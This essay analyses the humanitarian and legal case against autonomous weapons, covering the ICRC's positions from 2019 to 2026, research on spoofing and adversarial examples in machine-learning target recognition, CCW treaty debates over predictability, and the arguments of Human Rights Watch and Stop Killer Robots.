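# Unpredictability and spoofing in the humanitarian case against autonomous weapons

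## The ICRC's 2019 warning about unpredictable and easily deceived AI

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Its software compares sensor readings of the surroundings with a target profile, a generalized set of readings such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signature, and a match triggers a strike. An air-defence gun in autonomous mode, for example, fires when an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and along a certain kind of path. The person who switched the gun on did not choose that object. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) technical report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) traces the risk of all such weapons to the user not knowing the specific target, or exactly when and where the attack will happen.

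Such weapons are already in service. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 49 of them in a 2017 survey that the ICRC used. Most protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming missiles and shells. Some are loitering weapons, a cross between a missile and a drone, which search an area for signals from a particular type of radar and attack the source. As of 2019, almost all of them worked under live human supervision, and none in use attacked people without a human's authorization.

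International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. The rule of distinction allows them to attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires them to reduce the risk to civilians further where they can. Applying these rules requires judgement about a particular place and moment, and a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit has little basis for that judgement.

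The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organization in Geneva that protects and assists victims of armed conflict and works to strengthen international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch is a non-governmental organization that investigates abuses worldwide. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of campaign groups that Human Rights Watch helped to launch in 2013. All three want new international law on autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular arms. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the discussions.

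In 2019, the ICRC made three claims that form part of the humanitarian case against autonomous weapons: that the user cannot know what the weapon will strike, that machine-learning software is opaque, and that an enemy can deliberately deceive the system. These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true without another. For example, an army that lays a landmine does not know who will step on it, even though it understands how the pressure plate works.

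### What the ICRC said about machine learning

On 6 June 2019 the ICRC published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), a twelve-page paper that also covers cyber operations, disinformation and the "decision-support" software that advises commanders. The ICRC did not oppose new military technology as such, and it accepted that more precise weapons may help armies spare civilians. Most of its technical doubts are in section 5.2 of the paper.

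Those doubts do not apply to every AWS. Existing weapons of this type, the ICRC noted, generally run on simple software whose rules a programmer wrote in advance. An engineer with access to the code can read them. The warnings about machine learning concern a possible next generation of weapons, built around software for "automatic target recognition". (The same software can also recommend targets to a person who then decides, and it has the same faults there.)

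In machine learning, developers give an algorithm many examples, such as images with labels, instead of writing the rules themselves. The algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until the model's outputs fit the labels. How the model behaves depends heavily on the quantity and quality of the examples, and even the developers find it hard to tell when training is complete or what the system has learned. The ICRC added that the same system may respond differently to the same situation. Taken literally, this is true only of some systems, since a model that has stopped training will normally return the same output for an identical input. But no two camera frames of a street are identical, and a small difference can change the result, so the concern still applies to a soldier in the field.

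According to the ICRC, a system is even less predictable if it keeps learning after deployment, because new data changes the model and engineers' earlier tests were of a version no longer in use. The ICRC's technical report cites a Microsoft chatbot that soon began to express extremist views. Most civilian developers avoid this by stopping the training before release. Weapon makers could do the same, so continued learning is a reason to forbid one design choice but a rather weak reason to object to AWS in general.

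Opacity is harder to eliminate through design. A deep neural network, the type of model behind most image recognition, turns an image into a label through a vast number of small calculations, without an explanation of the result. Users often cannot find out how or why an input led to a particular output. One danger is that a system may score well in tests for the wrong reasons. The ICRC gave the example of an algorithm trained only on images of cats on chairs. It may recognize cats only when they are on chairs, or label a chair as a cat.

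That is also a case of bias, which here means systematic error and need not involve prejudice. The ICRC expected bias to be a significant problem in war because high-quality, representative data for military tasks is scarce. An army is unlikely to have labelled data on every vehicle it might meet, in every season and state of damage. It may also introduce errors by using a system outside the setting it was designed for.

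The last item is what computer scientists call the semantic gap. To a vision algorithm, a cat is a large array of numbers representing pixels. The algorithm can sort such arrays into "cat" and "not cat" without any concept of a cat, so it can make mistakes that no human would, such as classifying a cat as a football. Engineers can test for such mistakes more easily than they can test whether software understands anything, and the ICRC's argument depends only on the mistakes. The ICRC also granted that algorithms may sort test images faster and more accurately than people do, so its objection concerns the type of error more than the number of errors. A weapon could make fewer mistakes than a tired gunner and still make some that nobody would think to guard against. How much this matters depends on whether one cares mainly about the total harm or about the commander's ability to foresee it.

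### Predictability and reliability

The ICRC condensed its technical report into sixteen paragraphs for the GGE, in a working paper also titled *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). The paper distinguished reliability, which measures how often a system fails, from predictability, which measures how it will perform in a particular circumstance. The ICRC used "predictability" in a narrow sense, which requires knowing the process by which a system works, and in a broad sense, which requires knowing the outcome of using it.

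The full report illustrates this with the anti-personnel mine. A mine may be highly reliable, exploding whenever enough weight presses on it, and its process is fully understood. But the army that laid it cannot say who will set it off or when, and civilians have suffered severely as a result. A loitering weapon that hunts radars raises the same problem. It may detect the right type of signal every time, but its user does not know which radar it will attack, where that radar will be, or whether civilians will be next to it.

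Better engineering alone will therefore not make outcomes predictable. The weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so outcomes would remain uncertain even if the software were flawless. The ICRC says that limiting the weapon's task, environment, area and operating time reduces this uncertainty. Every AWS has uncertain outcomes, and machine learning adds uncertainty about the process itself.

No weapon is fully predictable, as a sceptic may point out. A family can walk into the path of an artillery shell after the gun has fired. The ICRC's answer was that the gunner at least chose the target, the time and the place. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. The user of an air-defence system that runs for ten minutes on a ship in empty sea faces much less uncertainty than the user of a loitering weapon with a whole province to search. The 2019 texts do not specify how much uncertainty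 is too much. The ICRC acknowledged the difficulty in its discussion of self-driving cars, where it asked whether it is good enough for software to label an object "94% pedestrian", or whether the figure must be 99.9%. Any such figure is only an estimate, because engineers cannot test every situation that a system may meet.

### Spoofing and the turtle

Spoofing means feeding a system false signals or appearances so that it misreads its surroundings. The ICRC argues that armies should assume their adversaries will try to trick their systems. Machine-learning systems are particularly vulnerable, both to physical changes in the environment and to inputs generated by another machine-learning system. The ICRC therefore expects such systems to be even harder to trust in war than in civilian life. The technical report makes the comparison with city traffic. Researchers had shown that a few small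 stickers could make image-recognition software take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, but most people on a street are not trying to fool the cars, whereas adversaries in a war are constantly trying to fool each other's systems.

In its working paper, the ICRC wrote that spoofing "amplifies" the problems of predictability and reliability, and there is a good statistical reason to agree. Suppose a system misreads one image in a thousand during trials. A commander can use that rate to predict failures in the field only as long as the images there resemble those in the trials. An enemy who knows how to find an image the system misreads can present it every time, so the failure rate in peacetime testing is a poor guide to the failure rate in battle.

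The ICRC did not, however, compare machine learning with anything else. Camouflage and dummy tanks have fooled human observers for a century, and a decoy transmitter could mislead a rule-based weapon that reacts to radar signals. The claim that machine learning is *especially* easy to deceive rests on research into adversarial examples, inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system misclassify them, such as the plastic turtle the ICRC cited.

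The turtle comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). Researchers already knew how to make a classifier mislabel a digital image by altering it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. But these alterations tended to stop working when the camera angle or lighting changed, and some experts concluded that real-world systems might be safe in practice. Athalye and colleagues looked for a surface pattern that would work on average over a range of viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions, while staying close to the object's ordinary appearance. They had full access to the workings of the classifier, a standard model called InceptionV3, and picked the false labels at random. Then they 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each.

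| Object | False label the researchers chose | Classified as that label | Other wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had recognized the same objects without the altered pattern in all of a large number of photographs. The experiment showed that adversarial examples can be physical objects as well as images on a screen. It did not involve a weapon or a military sensor, and the researchers could inspect the model they set out to fool, which an enemy usually cannot do. The ICRC acknowledged part of this limitation when it noted that an image that tricks one algorithm may not trick others. The June paper mentions the turtle without any such caveat.

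### Attacks and defences since then

Later tests on commercial cars gave more mixed results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took published methods for hiding road signs from a camera and tested them on four car models sold in the United States, without inside knowledge of the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of method, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Against certain functions of certain cars, though, an attack worked every time. Part of the explanation is that the cars' software keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker hiding a sign therefore has to defeat the camera at every moment when it might detect the sign, while an attacker faking a sign has to succeed only once. If target-recognition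 software stored its detections in a similar way, hiding a target from it would be harder than causing a false detection, which is the more worrying failure for civilians.

Defences have improved as well. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that disrupt a detector. They measured how well detectors found pedestrians using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. Under attack, 11 detectors averaged about 31 without a defence and about 77 with the best one. Defences that did well on digital images mostly did well with printed patches too. But attackers could get past many defences if they knew which one was in use. One defence that held up comparatively well against such attackers took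 about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving target, and tended to mistake people for patches in the physical trials.

Scarce training data, which the ICRC had listed as a source of bias, makes defence even harder because the usual ways of hardening a detector need many images. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem with an overhead traffic camera and fewer than 1,000 training images. On images without a patch, a detector trained with their new method recognized cars with a confidence of over 0.90, where 1 is certainty. Under attack, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, and the gains held in physical trials with printed patches.

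None of these teams promises security against attacks that have not yet been invented. The US standards agency NIST (2025) described many of the advances in defence as "empirical and limited in nature", meaning that engineers adopt them because they seem to work. The widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers can often supply. All of this evidence comes from civilian settings, with ordinary cameras, cars and pedestrians, and a military system that combines several types of sensor might or might not be harder to deceive. The evidence supports a more moderate version of the ICRC's claim. Deceiving a machine-learning system is possible and sometimes easy, but attacks on commercial products fail more often than the early laboratory results suggested, and nobody can say in advance how well a given system will withstand a determined opponent.

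### What the ICRC asked for

The June paper's main conclusion is that people must keep control and judgement over any use of AI that may have serious consequences for human life, above all decisions to kill, injure or destroy. The ICRC did not think this would be enough, because a supervisor may trust the machine too much or have too little time to step in. It therefore also asked for systems that are predictable, reliable and free from bias, transparency about how they reach their outputs, and rigorous testing in realistic environments before use. It wrote that these considerations "may ultimately lead to constraints" on how states design and use such systems. It also urged states to agree on international limits to autonomy in weapons, covering human supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon, the required level of predictability, and the conditions of use.

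Testing can only partly address this problem. According to the ICRC, engineers cannot test every situation, and they can hardly test for tricks that an enemy has not yet devised. In its August report the ICRC drew a harsher conclusion than it had in June. It doubted that armies could use AWS lawfully in any but the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments, and it questioned whether machine learning could ever lawfully control the selection and attack of targets. The ICRC did not call for a ban in either text, and did so only in 2021.

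## The ICRC's 2021 call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons

On 12 May 2021, in a short position statement with a longer background paper, the ICRC (2021) called on states to adopt "new legally binding rules" on AWS. It had urged them since 2015 to agree on limits, but had left open whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or practices shared among armies. The ICRC now argued that existing IHL does not answer every question AWS raise, and that new rules should clarify how current law applies and also add to it. It still welcomed political declarations and technical standards, but as a complement to binding rules.

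Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, launched the paper in an online briefing for diplomats. In that speech, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, he said that the recommendations would need further elaboration and that it was up to states to decide their content.

### Two bans and a set of restrictions

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and those designed or used to apply force against human beings. All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on the type of target, on how long, how widely and how often the weapon may strike, and on the situations in which an army may use it. A person would have to supervise the weapon effectively and be able to switch it off in time.

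The ICRC's case for its proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons is mainly ethical: it holds that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies. The ban also has a legal basis, because IHL protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. People surrender in too many ways for a target profile to capture, and a soldier who was a lawful target when the commander launched the weapon may be badly wounded by the time it arrives. The ethical objection applies even to predictable weapons, so this ban would cover a system that recognized lawful targets perfectly. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons therefore matters most for AWS that attack objects, such as vehicles, radars and ships.

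Campaigners liked the combination of bans and regulation. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a statement by the weapons-law group Article 36, described an emerging consensus on this approach and noted that an opinion from the French defence ministry's ethics committee made a similar division. The ICRC has kept to its proposal since. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that the ICRC's current president and the UN Secretary-General repeated the call for both bans in August 2026.

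### From unpredictable to indiscriminate

The ICRC's legal case for banning unpredictable autonomous weapons relies on a technical argument. Some steps in the case apply to all autonomous weapons, and others only to some.

| Step in the argument | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. | Every AWS |
| More types of target, a larger area, a longer mission or a more crowded setting widens the range of possible outcomes. | Every AWS, to a degree that depends on how an army uses it |
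| Machine learning makes it extremely difficult to understand how the weapon works, whatever its surroundings, and so to predict and explain what it does. | Opaque AWS only |
| Users who cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot control and limit the weapon's effects. | Any AWS with unforeseeable triggers, which includes opaque ones |
| If users cannot limit a weapon's effects as IHL requires, in its normal or expected circumstances of use, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and already illegal. | Any weapon |

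A weapon cannot be indiscriminate merely because its user does not know the specific target. If that were enough, the guns that defend warships against missiles would be illegal, and the ICRC does not think they are. The operator of such a gun does not know which missile will set it off but can be fairly sure that only a fast incoming object on a certain path will. The user needs to foresee what kind of thing will trigger a strike and what else the strike will damage. The argument is strong only when the user cannot foresee these either.

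Opaque software is the ICRC's main example of what makes a weapon unpredictable, but the link between opacity and unpredictability is looser than the ICRC implies. People can often predict what they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, relying on the effects they had seen in a great many patients. Similarly, an army could run an opaque target-recognition system through thousands of trials and learn fairly well what it fires at. But war is full of conditions that the trials did not include, so their usefulness depends on the mission. They would be quite a good guide to how the system behaves over open sea, but not to how it behaves in a city.

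The ICRC's case is stronger for weapons that keep learning during use, since earlier trials may no longer describe how they behave. Neither the lawyers who review such a weapon before an army adopts it nor the soldiers who later use it can determine whether it is lawful, because its behaviour may change.

The paper also argues that if nobody can explain why a weapon hit a particular person or object, it is hard to hold anyone to account for a violation. This is a serious problem, but it does not by itself make a weapon indiscriminate, since a weapon could strike only tanks for reasons that no engineer can reconstruct. The word "explained" in the proposed ban is therefore justified more by accountability than by the rule against indiscriminate weapons.

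The ban would also reach beyond machine learning, because it covers AWS "designed or used" in an unpredictable way. Suppose an army leaves a weapon with a simple heat sensor beside a road junction for a month. Its engineers fully understand the sensor, but no one can predict whether a troop carrier, an ambulance or a tractor will set it off. The ban would seem to cover that use. But the ICRC also proposes limits on the area and duration of use for AWS that remain legal, and it does not say when a mission that lasts too long or covers too wide an area becomes a banned use rather than a breach of those limits.

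### Cars, jeeps and the purpose of the restrictions

The background paper gives a simple example of how a weapon that is not banned can go wrong. An army gives an autonomous weapon a target profile meant to match military jeeps or personnel carriers, and a civilian car or bus triggers the weapon. Maurer's speech included a worse version, in which a weapon mistakes civilian buses for troop transports and strikes all of them over a wide area while its user cannot stop it.

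Of these restrictions, keeping the weapon away from civilians helps most, because it leaves no civilian cars nearby to trigger a strike. It also protects people who would otherwise be near a real military jeep when the weapon correctly attacks it. The ICRC mentions the high seas far from shipping lanes, fenced military compounds and air exclusion zones as places where this separation is realistic. A smaller area and a shorter mission reduce the number of cars that might come past, and a cap on strikes limits how many buses a faulty profile can destroy. Supervision helps only after something has started to go wrong, and only if the operator notices quickly.

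The limit on target types addresses a different problem, which is that an object's legal status can change. The ICRC suggests allowing AWS to attack only military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as warships and military radars. A civilian truck can become a lawful target while fighters are using it and stop being one when they return it, and an identical truck beside it may never have been a target. A sensor reading of a truck's shape cannot establish whether the truck is a lawful target. Restricting AWS to objects whose legal status is stable avoids this problem, but it would not save the driver of a car that looks like a jeep. To protect that driver, the army needs a better target profile or has to use the weapon in an area without cars.

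### Spoofing is missing from the 2021 argument

In 2019 the ICRC warned that enemies would try to trick machine-learning systems, but it did not use that warning as a ground for the ban it called for in 2021. The background paper does not discuss decoys or adversarial examples, and it mentions hacking only as a danger to remote-controlled weapons. Hackers might cut off or take over the link to a drone, or make a remote-controlled weapon start firing autonomously. The ICRC's example of a weapon close to being autonomous is the "sentry gun" at some borders and military bases. It could already select human targets by itself, but as far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorize each use of force. A software upgrade, a change of doctrine, a malfunction or a hack could remove that person from the process.

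The case for the 2021 ban does not depend on enemy deception, since an ordinary street or a weapon's own software can make the weapon unpredictable. An enemy with a decoy can fool even a weapon that its users understand perfectly well. The ICRC did not connect the two problems in 2021, though it could have argued that if deception is part of the expected circumstances of war, a user who cannot predict how a weapon will respond to it cannot predict the weapon's effects in those circumstances. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022), the wider network to which the ICRC belongs, again mentioned that opponents' countermeasures can manipulate machine-learning systems, as one of several humanitarian and security concerns.

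### Would autonomous weapons do better than people?

Supporters of autonomous weapons say these weapons could be more precise than directly controlled ones and might comply with international humanitarian law better than people do. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry. If software made fewer mistakes than they do, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

The ICRC replied that this compares the wrong things. IHL places its duties on people, whichever weapon they use, so the comparison should be between people who use ordinary weapons against targets they choose and people who use AWS against targets they have not specifically chosen, rather than between a human and a machine. In the ICRC's view, an AWS worsens any difficulty commanders already have in foreseeing and limiting the effects of an attack, because they know less about what it will hit and when.

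The reframing is right about who is responsible, but it does not settle whether remote operators or commanders using AWS would harm fewer civilians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote operators wrongly hit a civilian vehicle in three of every hundred strikes, and that an AWS in the same area does so in two. The commander using the AWS knows less about each strike, but fewer civilians die. The ICRC gives no data to show that AWS would make more of these errors than remote operators. The answer probably depends on the setting, since a convoy in a desert is very different from a street market.

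The two sides disagree about precision partly because they use the word in different senses. In one sense, a weapon is precise if it hits the point it aims at, and an AWS can be excellent at that. The ICRC's claim that AWS "actually weaken precision and accuracy" concerns the choice of target, where a general profile replaces a decision about a particular object.

The ICRC's better answer is that armies can get most of the benefit without the autonomy. The same sensors and software could help a person recognize a target, and that person would then decide whether to attack. The ICRC does not object to such technology in either the paper or Maurer's speech. This answer works when the person has enough time and a working connection to the weapon. Incoming missiles often leave too little time, which is why air-defence systems have autonomous modes and why the ICRC would restrict these systems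 rather than ban them. A failed connection is a harder case for the ICRC's answer.

### Jamming as a reason for autonomy

The operator of a remote-controlled drone needs a communication link to trigger a strike, and an enemy can jam, cut or hack that link. An AWS can continue its attack without one. The ICRC listed this among the military benefits that proponents see in AWS. It then disputed their claims about precision and legal compliance but did not directly answer the point about jamming.

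Armies were already taking the point seriously. According to Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, General John Murray, who then led the US Army's modernization command, had warned in January 2021 that humans might be unable to supervise drone swarms in future battles where communications were heavily contested. Article 36 cited a UN expert panel's report on fighting in Libya in 2020, which described loitering munitions programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator. The passage it quoted does not establish whether any particular strike was carried out without that connection.

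Jamming makes the ICRC's own restrictions difficult to meet. It makes autonomy attractive, but it also prevents the supervision and timely deactivation that the ICRC wants to require, since an operator who cannot reach the weapon cannot stop it. By March 2024 the ICRC had a partial solution. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* asked for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible". A weapon that its user cannot deactivate would need a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes it, and a back-up, such as a battery that runs out, so that it does not remain active after its military purpose has ended. This limits how long a lost weapon is dangerous, but it does not protect a civilian driver who encounters the weapon before then.

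The war in Ukraine has made jamming an everyday problem for drone crews, but it has shown that armies can respond without letting weapons choose their targets. By 2025 both sides were flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, and using software that keeps a drone on course to a target after the pilot has picked it. Drones with this software are not AWS under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which excludes weapons whose autonomy lies only in functions such as navigation or "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined. Armies may therefore keep much of the military advantage under a strict treaty. Such a treaty would constrain drones that lose their link before the pilot has found a target and then search for one themselves.

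At the GGE's session of 31 August to 4 September 2026, Ukraine's delegation supported keeping predictability and reliability as criteria, saying that any responsible user of such weapons would want both, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A diplomatic statement is not evidence of what an army does at the front, but it suggests that a state fighting under jamming can still support such criteria. Turkey's delegation was more protective of the technology. According to the same transcript, it accepted measures against bias in AWS but did not want them to discourage AI models that can withstand jamming.

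The ICRC could have made one more reply to the jamming argument in 2021 but did not. Removing a weapon's radio link protects it from attacks on the link, but its cameras and other sensors can still be deceived. A jammed drone may only fail to attack, whereas a deceived AWS may attack the wrong target with no operator able to notice. Autonomy may still benefit the army on balance, but some of the added risk falls on civilians who had no part in the decision.

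### How predictable is "sufficiently" predictable?

Within days of the ICRC's announcement, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, foresaw another problem. He told Defense One that if the recommendations gained support, the debate would turn to what terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon" mean. The ICRC's own paper ended by inviting states to discuss exactly what the proposed bans would cover.

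The 2021 wording was ambiguous even in its grammar. A ban on weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" might cover a weapon that fails any one of these tests, or only a weapon that fails them all. The ICRC's 2024 submission was clearer. It proposed to ban an AWS unless a user can do both of the following in all normal or expected circumstances of use:

1. understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function, and in particular what will trigger it to apply force;
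2. predict the weapon's effects and limit them as IHL requires.

An opaque weapon that performed very well in trials might pass the test about effects but would still fail the one about functioning. The ICRC thus made the ban stricter for machine learning and easier to read. It asked that users be able to predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", taking into account the risk of error or malfunction. This standard could allow a weapon with a small, known error rate, but the ICRC did not say how small the rate must be.

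States have since argued over whether to qualify such requirements with a word like "adequately". The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, called for users to be able to anticipate and control effects "adequately". By the session in late summer 2026, the chair had removed similar language from another paragraph, on how well states must understand their weapons, because some delegations found it ambiguous. Turkey wanted "adequately" restored, arguing that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. France, Australia and Singapore also wanted a qualifier, and the United Kingdom preferred "sufficiently". France added that complete explainability may be neither possible nor necessary.

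Other delegations questioned the concepts themselves. Russia said it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant in practice and could not easily accept them without definitions. India was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", which are not terms of IHL. The United States argued that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and proposed testing its reliability instead. Pakistan defended the disputed words, arguing that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if they can anticipate its behaviour, and that this judgement is meaningful only if the weapon behaves consistently.

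Without the adverb, no weapon meets the standard, not even an ordinary artillery shell, but including it means each army may decide for itself what is adequate. Vague standards are common in IHL, and the rule of proportionality has long relied on the word "excessive", but a commander applies that rule to a particular attack, considering a specific village and military advantage. The ban that the ICRC proposed in 2024 would also cover developing, producing and stockpiling weapons, so a manufacturer would have to know whether a design is banned years before anyone knows where an army will use it.

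## How Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots use the argument

Human Rights Watch called for a ban more than eight years before the ICRC did. In November 2012 it published *Losing Humanity* with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. *Losing Humanity* argued that "fully autonomous weapons" would be unable to obey IHL. It said a robot could not tell soldiers from civilians where fighters wear no uniform, because that requires reading people's intentions. It also said a robot could not weigh civilian harm against military advantage and would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing. Human Rights Watch also warned that an enemy might deceive such a weapon by concealing arms or exploiting the limits of its sensors. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), Stop Killer Robots began by demanding a preemptive ban on developing,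 producing and using these weapons.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Within three months, Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, replied with *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), which accused Human Rights Watch of blurring two sets of rules. Some rules make a weapon unlawful in itself, which is why an army may not use biological weapons even against enemy soldiers. Other rules make only a particular use unlawful, such as shooting a civilian with a rifle. Schmitt's main example was the SCUD missile, which Iraq fired at cities in the 1991 Gulf War. Those attacks were illegal because the missile was too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably, but Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in open desert.

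By the same reasoning, an AWS that cannot tell a tank from a bus may still be a lawful weapon, because an army could send it against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. Schmitt would call an AWS indiscriminate by nature only if it could not attack lawfully in any of the circumstances it was intended for. An anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would have to distinguish civilians from fighters, while one designed for places without civilians would need a limit on its range or operating time to keep it there.

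Schmitt also thought a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. When several feasible means would achieve the same result, IHL requires commanders to choose the one likely to harm civilians least, which might one day be an autonomous weapon. People make terrible mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

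This is a good answer to the claim that every AWS is already illegal. It is a weaker objection to a new treaty, since states can ban a weapon that has some lawful uses, as many did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

### Arbitrary killing and discrimination

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), also written with the Harvard clinic, relies mainly on human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as in war. The argument therefore now covers police forces, which rarely work in places without civilians.

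The right to life forbids arbitrary killing. For police, that means lethal force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could judge whether force meets these conditions from a tone of voice or a facial expression. It adds that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed robot, and may show fear that the robot could classify as a threat. If so, the weapon changes the behaviour it is meant to assess, and training it on recordings of people facing human officers would not show it how people react to a robot.

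In war, a killing is generally arbitrary if it violates IHL, so the rules of distinction and proportionality apply here too. This part of the argument depends on unpredictability. Developers cannot foresee every battlefield situation, and Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that they could build a system able to weigh civilian harm lawfully in one they did not anticipate.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, lists "lack of predictability" among the things that can make a killing arbitrary. Human Rights Watch quotes the phrase but bases little of its argument on it. That may be wise, because the Committee seems to be concerned with whether people can foresee how the state will treat them, while the ICRC is concerned with whether the user can foresee what the weapon will do. A gun that shot everyone who entered a fenced zone would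 be very predictable to its user, but the killings could still be arbitrary.

The discrimination argument is about who suffers from the errors. Human Rights Watch cites a test of three commercial systems that classified people's gender from their faces. The error rate for light-skinned men was never above 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women it exceeded 20% in one system and 34% in the other two. Classifying gender is a different task from recognizing targets, so the figures show that such gaps can occur but don't establish how large they would be in a weapon. Another example is a model that a weapon might use, which would have applied force to a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. Training the model on more data did not correct the error and increased its confidence.

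According to Human Rights Watch, opacity makes such bias worse because an operator who cannot see why the system chose someone may not notice the error in time. That is true during an attack, but engineers can measure bias beforehand without understanding the software, by comparing error rates between groups, as the researchers did with the gender classifiers. However, they have to think of the right groups and situations to test, and few would have thought to test a wheelchair going backwards.

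### A strike that nobody foresaw

Unpredictability matters most in the argument about accountability. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch argues that if a court treated the operator of an AWS as its commander, the operator would often be unable to foresee an unlawful strike, and so unable to prevent it. It adds that punishing the machine afterwards would be meaningless. Opaque software adds to the difficulty, as the ICRC had also argued.

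Suing the makers would be hard too. US law largely shields military contractors, for instance when the government approved the design and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Human Rights Watch also thinks it would often be unfair to blame programmers, who have limited control over what a weapon does once an army is using it. Many victims would have neither the money for a lawsuit nor access to the technical evidence they would need.

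The gap exists, but it is probably narrower than this suggests. Human Rights Watch accepts that anyone who uses an autonomous weapon with a clear intent to kill unlawfully could be criminally liable. Schmitt adds that a person who launches one where excessive civilian harm is likely has already broken the law, whichever targets the weapon selects. A commander who sends a weapon known to be erratic into a town is in a similar position.

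The remaining case is the rare failure of a weapon with a good record. The more reliable the weapon, the harder it is to show that its user should have expected the mistake. Better engineering would therefore reduce wrongful deaths, but a larger share of those deaths might go unpunished. The same is true when a well-maintained missile loses its guidance, which most people would call an accident. The campaigners' case depends on treating a machine's choice of the wrong target as worse than such an accident.

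### When software only advises

One remedy, which the ICRC suggested in 2021, is to have a person decide on each strike with the software's help. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions that June, gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. The briefing covers tools that advise the people who choose targets, rather than AWS.

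Armies are adopting these software tools faster than anyone can test them properly. Human Rights Watch argues that attackers cannot limit effects they cannot anticipate, so using such a tool in an attack breaks IHL even if no civilian is hurt. This resembles the ICRC's argument that unpredictable weapons are indiscriminate, but applies it to software that does not itself fire weapons.

Speed makes checking harder. The British army's prototype targeting system, ASGARD, is supposed to cut the time needed for a strike from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses to work this fast cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

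People also tend to trust a computer's output even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. The briefing's example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly generated tens of thousands of names of suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Human Rights Watch cites reporting by +972 Magazine that intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, and in many cases checked only that the target was male. They did this even though they knew some of the names were wrong.

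Human Rights Watch blames the opacity not only on neural networks but also on trade secrets, military classification, missing documentation and poor training, which a more transparent algorithm would not fix. Together with Stop Killer Robots, it wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states require, among other things, that all systems used in military operations be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

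### Meaningful human control as the dividing line

If 20 seconds of human review can be close to worthless, a treaty that merely required a human to be involved would achieve little. The campaigners therefore ask for meaningful human control, their standard for how far a person must understand, limit and direct a weapon's use of force. The treaty that Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots propose has three main parts:

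1. a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force;
2. bans on AWS that by their nature operate without such control, and on AWS that target people;
3. duties to keep every other AWS under meaningful human control whenever someone uses it.

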